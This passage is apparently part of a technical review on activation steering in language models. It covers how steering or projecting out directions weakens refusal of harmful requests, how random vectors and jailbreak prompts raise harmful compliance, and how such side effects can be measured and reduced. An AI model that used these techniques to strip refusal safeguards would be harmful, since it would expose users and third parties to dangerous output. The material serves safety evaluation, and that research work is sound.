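Part of the conflict might come from using the average of the two angles, which is a poor measure of decision coupling. The plots also summarise the data differently. When Sharma and colleagues divided the pairs into three groups by angle, overlap helped predict effects at small angles in Gemma and Llama, but much less in Mistral, so they describe the agreement between models as qualitative.

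### Five topics, one decision

Every column of the cross-effect tables for refusal measures the same decision margin after prompts with the same template, and only the topic of the request differs. An intervention that only made the word COMPLY more likely at that position would lower the margin in every column and produce the nearly constant rows that Sharma and colleagues found.

Their results are therefore good evidence that it is hard to weaken refusal of one kind of request without also weakening refusal of other kinds. Joad and colleagues found much the same when they used their 11 directions to strengthen refusal.

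*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) is a partial exception, because it examines how a model refuses as well as how often. It takes two category directions in Gemma-2-9B and measures how far each one's style of refusal carries over to requests for the model's system prompt, with random directions as controls. The two directions consistently behaved differently when the researchers removed them, added them or tested whether they were sufficient. Some asymmetries between refusal directions may therefore be real, but a decision margin can't detect differences in style.

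The results are much weaker evidence about effects between different behaviours. In their introduction, Sharma and colleagues give the example of an intervention on refusal that also alters sycophancy or deception, but they never removed a refusal subspace and measured sycophancy, or the reverse. Their sycophancy experiment removes the subspace for one subject and measures agreement on another. This shows that their method works on a second behaviour, but it doesn't test whether refusal and sycophancy affect each other.

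A direct test would need a separate measure for each behaviour. It would also need a decision subspace for each, because a direction close to the choice between REFUSE and COMPLY might be far from the choice between agreeing with a user and correcting them.

### Geometry and side effects across 67 behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on different behaviours. They used 67 behaviours, ranging from concision and thoroughness to the detection of harmful intent, and found a difference-in-means direction for each one in three models. They kept the directions that reliably changed the behaviour, which left 52 in Gemma-3-4B, 52 in Gemma-3-12B and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B.

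They added each direction at five strengths while the model answered 96 prompts of six kinds, from ambiguous requests to borderline harmful ones. They sampled four answers at each strength, and another language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours. They measured the effect of steering one behaviour on another as the slope of the second behaviour's score against steering strength. To compare effects within a model, they multiplied each slope by the range of strengths over which the text stayed coherent.

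Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007. One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in all three models. In ordinary answers without steering, the largest pattern accounted for only about 10%, so the steering itself seems to make many behaviours change together.

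Similarity between steering directions predicted these effects poorly. When Ong and colleagues left out one behaviour at a time, the cosine between two directions explained at most 19% of the variation in the effects, and the best of several alternatives explained at most 23%. One reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric, while the effects often aren't. Among pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

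This objection applies fully to overlap, which is also symmetric. It doesn't apply to the angle between a behaviour and the decision subspace, because two behaviours can have different angles. But Ong and colleagues also tested a similar measure, the cosine between a steering direction and the refusal direction, and found no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal. They conclude that a low cosine with a safety direction is not evidence that steering is safe.

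Unlike Sharma and colleagues, they added directions instead of removing subspaces, judged whole answers instead of labels, and compared refusal directions instead of directions that track a margin. Their experiment therefore isn't a replication, but it is the closest available test of whether a nearby direction predicts side effects on refusal, and the result was negative.

The two studies also differ on what determines the size of an effect. In Sharma and colleagues' results for Gemma and Mistral, it depends almost entirely on which subspace they removed, whereas Ong and colleagues find that it depends mainly on which behaviour they measured. One would expect this difference if the first study measured one decision many times and the second measured many behaviours, some easier to change than others.

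### User personas and the refusal vector

An earlier study, *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), reached a more favourable conclusion about geometry. It examined how Llama 2 13B's impression of a user affects whether the model answers harmful requests. For each persona, such as a selfish or an altruistic user, the researchers turned about 100 statements of identity into yes-or-no questions. They subtracted the activations for one answer from those for the other and averaged the differences to get a persona vector. They built a refusal vector in the same way, from questions about declining to respond.

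They then added or subtracted each vector at layer 13 while Llama responded to 100 harmful requests that another model had rewritten to make the harm less obvious. Without steering, Llama answered 39% of them. The table shows the share it answered with steering, along with each vector's cosine with the refusal vector.

| Vector | Cosine with the refusal vector | Answered after adding it | Answered after subtracting it |
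|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 32% | 42% |
| Selfish user | 0.88 | 23% | 53% |
| Power-seeking user | 0.76 | 30% | 42% |
| Unlawful user | 0.74 | 32% | 48% |

Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that the geometry of a persona vector predicts its effect on refusal. It correctly predicts the sign of the effect, since the three persona vectors point broadly the same way as the refusal vector and subtracting any of them made refusal less likely.

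The sizes of the effects are less convincing evidence that the angle predicts the spread. The refusal vector is most similar to itself, but the vector for a selfish user had about three times its effect, measured by the gap between adding and subtracting. The vector for an unlawful user had a slightly lower cosine than the one for a power-seeking user, but a larger effect when subtracted. With 100 requests, each percentage has a standard error of about 5 points, so small differences may be due to chance. A control vector for users who prefer coffee to tea raised the share of answers to 45% when added.

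The researchers don't report a correlation between the cosines and the effects, and they compared the two after measuring the effects. The cosines may also partly reflect the format of the questions. Vectors for refusing and for fulfilling a request should point in opposite directions, but their cosine was positive at every layer they show, probably because both vectors came from prompts that ended in the answer "Yes".

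The study does clearly show that a vector with another purpose can have a side effect on refusal. In a further test, Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted steered activations into a prompt that asked about the user's motives. After they subtracted the vector for a selfish user, the model described harmful requests more charitably and was more likely to call the user's motives good. The vector may therefore change the model's judgement of harm more than its choice to refuse, which would be another reason for its effect to differ from the refusal vector's.

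### How easily a direction changes refusal

Geometry has been a better predictor of how strongly one has to steer to change the intended behaviour. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sparse autoencoder features related to refusal. It measured the required strength as the smallest multiple of a feature's direction, out of eight between 0.25 and 20, that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts.

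Before steering, they measured how crowded each feature's surroundings were by averaging the cosine between its direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbours in the autoencoder's dictionary. They propose that steering a feature also shifts the readings along its neighbours. When the neighbours also promote refusal, these small shifts add up, so less steering should be needed.

In Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, features in more crowded surroundings needed less steering. The rank correlation between crowding and the amount of steering needed was −0.546 across 73 features. In Gemma-2-2B, it ranged from −0.288 to −0.512 at two layers but was not significant at a third, close to the output. The relationship was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where the better of the two geometric measures, a feature's cosine with its nearest neighbour, had a correlation of −0.266 with the steering needed across 300 features.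 In Qwen3-8B, there was no relationship among the features that could reach the 10-point threshold.

Even the best result only ranks features by their side effects. A regression on the geometric measures explained almost none of the variation in those side effects. Khan and colleagues attribute this partly to having tested so few steering strengths. They counted refusals by matching phrases, which missed 42.5% of the refusals that an independent judge identified, so the true relationship could be stronger.

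In Gemma-2-9B, they found that directions surrounded by others that promote refusal change refusal more easily, which is close to what Sharma and colleagues propose. They estimated a refusal direction by averaging the selected features' directions, then measured how closely each feature's neighbours pointed along it. The neighbours of easily steered features had an average cosine of 0.129 with this direction, compared with 0.038 for the neighbours of features that were hard to steer.

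*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also finds that steering produces the intended behaviour more reliably when the individual activation differences used to compute the vector point in similar directions.

Neither result shows how far an intervention's effects will spread to other behaviours. Khan and colleagues suggest that features in crowded surroundings might also cause more side effects, because steering them moves more of their neighbours. They measured only refusal and left that test to future work. Such features might instead cause fewer side effects, since they need less steering to achieve the same change.

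## Checking for side effects and reducing them

Angles and overlaps don't reliably predict what steering will disturb, so anyone who steers a model has to compare its behaviour with and without steering. The comparison should cover the steered behaviour, refusal, other behaviours and general ability. It also needs a control, because a large enough push in any direction can change what a model does.

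### What to measure

| What to test | How to test it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | New prompts, not the ones used to find the direction | Little change, or a change only in wording |
| Refusal of harmful requests | A judge reads whole answers | More harmful answers than without steering |
| Refusal of harmless requests | The same judge | More refusals than without steering |
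| Other behaviours, such as sycophancy or bias | A separate test for each | A larger change than random vectors cause |
| General ability | Questions on knowledge and reasoning, and a check for fluent text | Lower accuracy or unusable answers |

Refusal should be tested on both harmful and harmless requests, because a model can score perfectly on the first by refusing everything and on the second by answering everything. Some of the harmless requests should use alarming words innocently, since models often refuse these by mistake. Some of the harmful ones should have a decision margin only slightly above zero, because a small loss of refusal will show up first in those requests.

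For activation addition, the control is a random vector of the same length, added at the same layer and tokens. For projection, a fairer control is to subtract a random vector with the same length as the component the real projection removes at each token. If projecting out v removes a component of length 14, the control subtracts 14u, where u is a random unit vector. This is fairer than projecting out a random direction, which hardly disturbs the model because an activation has almost no component along that direction.

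Comparing a direction with one random vector isn't enough, because a few random vectors will have unusually large effects. With 20 random vectors, a direction that is no different from them has only a 1 in 21 chance of producing the largest effect.

Sample size matters most for refusal. If steering makes a model comply with 2% of the harmful requests it used to refuse, a test with 100 of those requests has a 13% chance of finding no failures (0.98¹⁰⁰), while a test with 300 has a chance of about 0.2%. Running many tests makes false positives more likely. Among 17 tests at the 5% significance level, about one will appear to show a side effect by chance, so the threshold needs to be corrected for the number of tests.

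### Side effects across 17 data sets

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) carried out most of this check in *STEERINGSAFETY*, a framework first released as SteeringControl. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B towards one of three goals at a time: answering harmful requests, making fewer unsupported claims (hallucinations) or showing less bias. They then measured the effects on 17 data sets covering these behaviours and others, including reasoning, honesty, moral judgement and political views. Four of the data sets test social behaviours: sycophancy, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and trying to prolong a conversation.

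The framework tests each behaviour separately, so unlike a single decision margin, it can show, for example, whether weakening refusal also changes sycophancy.

Siu and colleagues call unintended changes entanglement and measure them as

entanglement = √[(1/n) Σ (steered score − unsteered score)²]

where n is the number of data sets outside the target behaviour. When the target is harmful requests, there are 16 others. An entanglement of 10 points could mean that all 16 scores moved by 10 points, or that one moved by 40 and the rest stayed the same. Improvements count as much as losses, so the number shows how much changed but not whether the model became worse. The separate scores are therefore worth reporting too.

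Social behaviours and moral and political judgement changed most, whatever the steering was for. Average entanglement for the most affected group was above 10% in Llama and around 5% in the other two models, and the largest loss on a social behaviour was 76%. Reasoning changed by less than 2%, so a check limited to general ability would have missed most of the side effects.

Weakening refusal consistently made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to prolong conversations. Some of its other effects depended on the model. Moral judgement and explicit bias became much worse in Llama but hardly changed in Qwen. One behaviour improved, as Llama and Qwen became less likely to distort an opinion when rewording it. Steering against hallucination moved political views to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama. Either shift would be hard to predict from the purpose of the steering.

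Siu and colleagues compared five steering methods by the ratio of effectiveness (improvement on the target behaviour) to entanglement. The table shows the ratios for weakening refusal.

| Method | What it does | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | Projects out the average difference at every layer | No result | 6.50 | 4.48 |
| Affine editing | Sets the reading along the average difference to a reference value, at one layer | 5.96 | 7.72 | 9.40 |
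| Contrastive activation addition | Adds the average difference from multiple-choice prompts | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Principal component | Adds the direction along which activations vary most | −0.25 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Linear artificial tomography | Adds the main direction of difference between random pairs of activations, at several layers | −0.73 | −0.28 | 0.30 |

These ratios can mislead. A negative ratio must mean that the target behaviour moved the wrong way, because entanglement can't be negative. Siu and colleagues instead take it to mean that entanglement grew more than the target behaviour improved. A high ratio can also come from an intervention that does very little. For example, linear artificial tomography scored 7.05 for reducing bias in Gemma, although its effectiveness was low.

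The three methods that add a vector may also have been too weak to change refusal. Siu and colleagues scaled each direction to length 1 and tried only whole-number strengths from −3 to 3. In a model whose activations are hundreds of units long, adding a vector at most 3 units long is a very small change. Low ratios for these methods are therefore poor evidence that addition causes more side effects than projection.

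Social behaviours were also the most sensitive to weakened refusal in two smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. None of the study's five methods used a random vector, so some of the entanglement could come from any disturbance to the model. A practitioner should add that control and allow longer answers, because the study's limit of 64 tokens is too short to detect a model that starts to comply and then refuses.

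Steering can also make a model stop giving valid answers. On the political questions, the steered models often gave answers that weren't among the permitted choices. Siu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the choices instead, so that a broken format wouldn't count as a change of opinion. Measuring the written answers is useful too, because those are what users see.

### Steering for unrelated purposes can weaken refusal

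Developers have reason to test refusal even when they steer a model towards a harmless topic. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that random vectors can make a model comply with harmful requests. They tested Llama, Qwen and Falcon models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Before steering, these models complied with 0% of harmful requests.

Their largest test combined 1,000 random vectors with 100 harmful requests. Across all combinations, Llama-3-8B complied 17% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 10%. Llama's rate ranged from 6% for requests for expert advice to 27% for requests about malware. In a separate test with a single request, steering Llama's middle layers had the most effect and its late layers much less.

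Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 directions from a sparse autoencoder, and it complied 11% of the time. This rate isn't comparable with the 17% for random vectors, which came from a different model and layer. In a test on one request with the same model, layer and strength, the autoencoder directions led to compliance 2 to 4 percentage points more often than random vectors did.

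The first version of *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that random vectors raised harmful compliance to between 2% and 27%, and that autoencoder directions raised it further. The abstract of the later version, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, gives a range of 1% to 13% and describes the autoencoder directions as having comparable potential for harm. Both versions support testing refusal after any strong intervention, but it is unclear whether a meaningful direction is more dangerous than a random one.

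By contrast, when Sharma and colleagues removed random planes, the decision margin barely changed. The two results are compatible because the interventions differed greatly in size. Korznikov and colleagues added vectors between 0.75 and 2 times as long as the average activation, whereas removing a random plane takes away only a tiny fraction of that length.

A short calculation suggests how such a large random vector could weaken refusal. In a space of thousands of dimensions, it will be almost perpendicular to the activation. If the activation has length 1 and the vector has length c, their sum has length √(1 + c²). When the model rescales the sum, everything that was in the original activation shrinks to

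1/√(1 + c²)

of its usual size. This is 80% when c is 0.75 and only 45% when c is 2. The signals that normally lead to refusal would shrink along with everything else.

Accidental overlap with the refusal direction is a less likely explanation. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction. Even with c at 2, adding the vector would move the activation along the refusal direction by only about 3% of the activation's length.

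Korznikov and colleagues counted incoherent answers as safe. The strongest steering made answers incoherent, so measured compliance didn't always rise with steering strength. A low rate of harmful answers at very high strength is therefore no evidence that the model still refuses.

Steering vectors for a particular behaviour can have much larger side effects. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports an audit of six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards self-awareness raised its rate of harmful answers from 4% to 42%. When the prompts also contained simple jailbreaks, the rate reached 80%.

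In that audit, steering vectors that overlapped more with the refusal direction tended to do more harm. Ong and colleagues found no such relationship across a much wider range of behaviours. The two studies measured refusal differently, and the audit included jailbreaks, which might expose a weakness that ordinary requests don't.

### Using a weaker intervention

The simplest way to reduce side effects is to steer less strongly. Sharma and colleagues tested this by removing the subspace for deceptive or malicious requests at five strengths. The table shows the largest cross-effect at each strength, in nats, and how many times larger it was than the self-effect.

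| Strength a | Gemma-2-9B, largest cross-effect | Multiple of self-effect | Llama-3-8B, largest cross-effect | Multiple of self-effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.2 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 1.7 | 0.48 | 1.1 |
| 0.50 | 1.08 | 1.4 | 1.10 | 1.1 |
| 0.75 | 2.09 | 1.2 | 1.78 | 1.1 |
| 1.00 | 3.33 | 1.0 | 2.50 | 1.1 |

Weaker interventions had smaller side effects, but the largest cross-effect was at least as large as the self-effect at every strength. In Gemma, weaker interventions were less selective. The first-order estimate predicts that weakening a small intervention leaves its selectivity roughly unchanged, because halving the strength halves both the intended effect and the side effects.

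Removing one dimension instead of two also makes the intervention smaller, but it did worse here. At full strength in Gemma, the self-effect was only 0.14 nats and the largest cross-effect was 0.90. In Llama, they were 0.36 and 0.72. Removing one dimension was the most selective choice in Gemma when averaged over all five categories, so the best number of dimensions seems to vary between categories.

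Reducing the steering strength helps more when side effects grow faster than the intended effect, which could happen if later layers correct only small disturbances. This is a reason to test several strengths and choose the lowest one that changes the target behaviour enough.

Siu and colleagues limited the size of their interventions indirectly, by discarding any that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on everyday instructions. They measured this change with KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical, and allowed an average of at most 0.1. Without this filter, interventions were at least as effective for refusal and hallucination, but entanglement increased in most cases and often more than doubled.

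The filter takes little compute because it requires no judge and no long answers. But it can reject every candidate a method produces. When the goal was to weaken refusal in Gemma-2-2B, no difference-in-means direction passed, so the method has no result in the table of ratios. Interventions that pass can still have side effects, and most of the entanglement that Siu and colleagues reported came from interventions that had passed.

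### Removing only what isn't shared

If side effects come from directions that two behaviours share, one remedy is to avoid changing those directions. Sharma and colleagues tried this with two subspaces, one for deceptive or malicious requests and one for sexual content. They found the closest pairs of directions between the subspaces and kept each pair with a cosine of at least 0.5 (an angle of at most 60 degrees). They treated the direction halfway between the two members of each pair as shared and removed it from the deceptive subspace, leaving the private part.

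| What was projected out | Gemma-2-9B, self-effect | Gemma-2-9B, largest cross-effect | Llama-3-8B, self-effect | Llama-3-8B, largest cross-effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole subspace | 3.26 | 3.33 | 2.20 | 2.50 |
| Private part | 1.14 | 1.19 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

The side effects shrank, but so did the intended effect. A fair comparison would reduce the strength on the whole subspace until its self-effect matched that of the private part. At that strength, the largest cross-effect would be about 1.45 nats in Gemma and 0.32 in Llama, interpolating between the strengths that Sharma and colleagues tested. The private part did slightly better than this weaker intervention on the whole subspace in Gemma and slightly worse in Llama. With one subspace and 20 test requests per category, neither difference is strong evidence.

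The private part also remains aligned with the direction for the other behaviour. For example, the directions p = (1, 0) and q = (0.5, 0.87) are 60 degrees apart, and the direction halfway between them is (0.87, 0.5). Removing that halfway direction from p leaves a vector along (0.5, −0.87). Its cosine with q is −0.5, whereas the cosine between p and q was 0.5, so the procedure has reversed the alignment without weakening it. The remaining alignment is weaker for directions that start closer together, but it is zero only if they are identical.

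Removing q itself from p would give a direction exactly perpendicular to q. A cleaner version of the experiment would remove the other behaviour's whole subspace from p, but this still might not separate the effects.

### Why perpendicular vectors can have the same side effects

A quantity can depend on two vectors even if they are perpendicular. Suppose the decision margin rises by 0.6 nats per unit along one coordinate and by 0.8 nats per unit along a perpendicular one. Adding 5 units along the first raises the margin by 3 nats, and adding 5 units along the second raises it by 4, so both interventions make refusal more likely.

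Sharma and colleagues suggest that making steering directions perpendicular often fails because the behaviours share some dimensions. Their own experiment on the private (unshared) part of a direction gives at least as much support to a simpler explanation, that many different directions can change the same decision. Later layers can also mix perpendicular directions, which is why Wollschläger and colleagues proposed representational independence as a stricter standard.

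The same problem limits a popular way of protecting refusal, which is to remove the refusal direction r from a steering vector before using it:

v' = v − (r·v)r

According to *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, this correction consistently reduced the harm in the models audited. But *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) cites evidence that it doesn't fully restore safety.

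A two-dimensional example shows why. Let r = (1, 0), and suppose the margin actually rises fastest along g = (0.8, 0.6), which is 37 degrees from r. Adding the steering vector v = (0.6, 0.8) changes the margin by g·v = 0.96 nats. Removing v's component along r leaves (0, 0.8), which still changes the margin by 0.48 nats, so the correction removes only half of the side effect.

Removing r from a steering vector can even create a side effect. The vector (0.6, −0.8) has no effect on the margin, because its two contributions cancel (0.48 − 0.48). Removing r deletes the first contribution and leaves (0, −0.8), which lowers the margin by 0.48 nats. Researchers therefore have to test the corrected vector as if it were new.

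*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* instead learns which direction to remove from the steering vector. It optimises for a direction whose removal preserves both refusal and the vector's intended effect. This makes sense because many directions can control refusal, and the one that a particular vector disturbs may not be the one that difference-in-means finds.

An option that takes less compute would be to remove the steering vector's component along g, the margin's gradient averaged over many requests. To first order, adding a small amount of the corrected vector should leave the average margin unchanged. The correction would become unreliable for strong steering, because the gradient changes as more of the vector is added, and for individual requests whose gradient differs from the average.

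### Steering only when a condition is met

Another approach is to leave the vector as it is and apply it to fewer prompts. CAST, or conditional activation steering, which Bruce Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares the activations on each prompt with a condition vector c. It steers only if

cos(h, c) > τ

where τ is a threshold chosen in advance. Suppose steering lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points on the prompts it affects. If the condition is met on 3% of ordinary prompts, average accuracy falls by only 0.3 points.

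Siu and colleagues combined this condition with each of their five methods, without the KL filter. For weakening refusal, conditional steering was as effective as unfiltered steering in all three models, and its entanglement was closer to that of filtered steering. For hallucination, it was generally more effective than either filtered or unfiltered steering, with only a small increase in entanglement.

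The condition worked badly for bias. Siu and colleagues had used everyday instructions to set the threshold, and they suggest that the bias questions were too similar to these instructions for the condition to separate the two. The condition also failed to prevent side effects in Llama when they steered the model to stop contradicting the text it was given. Llama became partly willing to answer harmful requests, showed far more explicit bias and did worse on moral questions.

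The reduction in average entanglement overstates what a condition achieves. Most data sets that measure side effects contain prompts very different from those meant to trigger the steering, so a working condition doesn't apply steering to them. On prompts that do trigger it, the side effects are as large as they would be without the condition. If a developer uses CAST to strengthen refusal of medical requests, the check should measure sycophancy and honesty in medical conversations as well as general ones. It should also measure how often the condition is met on prompts where it shouldn't be.

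### Projecting to a reference value

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) proposed affine concept editing, which sets the reading along a direction to a reference value instead of zero. In COSMIC, Siu and colleagues tried a version of this as an alternative to plain projection, using the average reading on harmless requests as the reference value. This edit should disturb harmless prompts less than plain projection does, because their readings are already near that average.

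Their ratios of effectiveness to entanglement partly support this. For weakening refusal, affine editing had a higher ratio than plain projection in Llama-3.1-8B (7.72 compared with 6.50), Qwen-2.5-7B (9.40 compared with 4.48) and Qwen-2.5-3B (8.29 compared with 7.41), but a lower one in Qwen-2.5-1.5B (3.84 compared with 4.55). In Gemma-2-2B, affine editing passed the KL filter and plain projection couldn't. For reducing bias, plain projection had the higher ratio in all three main models, with 5.46 compared with 4.08 in Llama and wider gaps in the other two.

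As in COSMIC, though, affine editing acted at one layer and plain projection at every layer, which could explain some of the advantage. A researcher would have to run both at the same layer to isolate the effect of the reference value.

### Rotating within a plane

Angular Steering rotates the activation within a chosen plane instead of adding a vector to it. If the activation has coordinates (x, y) in that plane, its length there is R = √(x² + y²), and rotating it to an angle φ gives

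x' = R cos φ

y' = R sin φ

For example, the point (3, 4) has R = 5. Rotating it to 0 degrees gives (5, 0), and rotating it to 180 degrees gives (−5, 0). Everything outside the plane stays the same, and so does the activation's total length. The model's rescaling step therefore doesn't shrink the rest of the activation, although it does shrink it after a very large addition.

Rotation can't prevent side effects on behaviours that also depend on the plane. If another behaviour used the second coordinate, rotating (3, 4) to (5, 0) would lower its reading from 4 to 0. A half turn changes every reading in the plane twice as much as projecting the plane out. The *STEERINGSAFETY* comparison doesn't include a rotation method, so it doesn't test whether rotation causes less entanglement than affine editing or plain projection.

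### An order of work

1. Before steering, decide which behaviours matter and how large a change in each would be acceptable. Include refusal of both harmful and harmless requests, whatever the steering is for.
2. Measure all of them on the unsteered model, using prompts that play no part in finding the direction.
3. Compute several candidate vectors. Treat a high cosine with a known refusal direction as a warning, but don't treat a low one as clearance.
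4. For each candidate, find the lowest strength that changes the target behaviour enough. Discard candidates that greatly change next-token probabilities on everyday prompts.
5. Run the full set of tests on the remaining candidates and on at least 20 random vectors that disturb the activations by the same amount. Read a sample of the answers as well as the scores.
6. If a side effect is too large, try a condition, a reference value or a corrected vector. Compare each with simply steering less, at a strength that gives the same effect on the target behaviour.
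7. Run all the tests again after every such change, and whenever the model, the system prompt or the layer changes.
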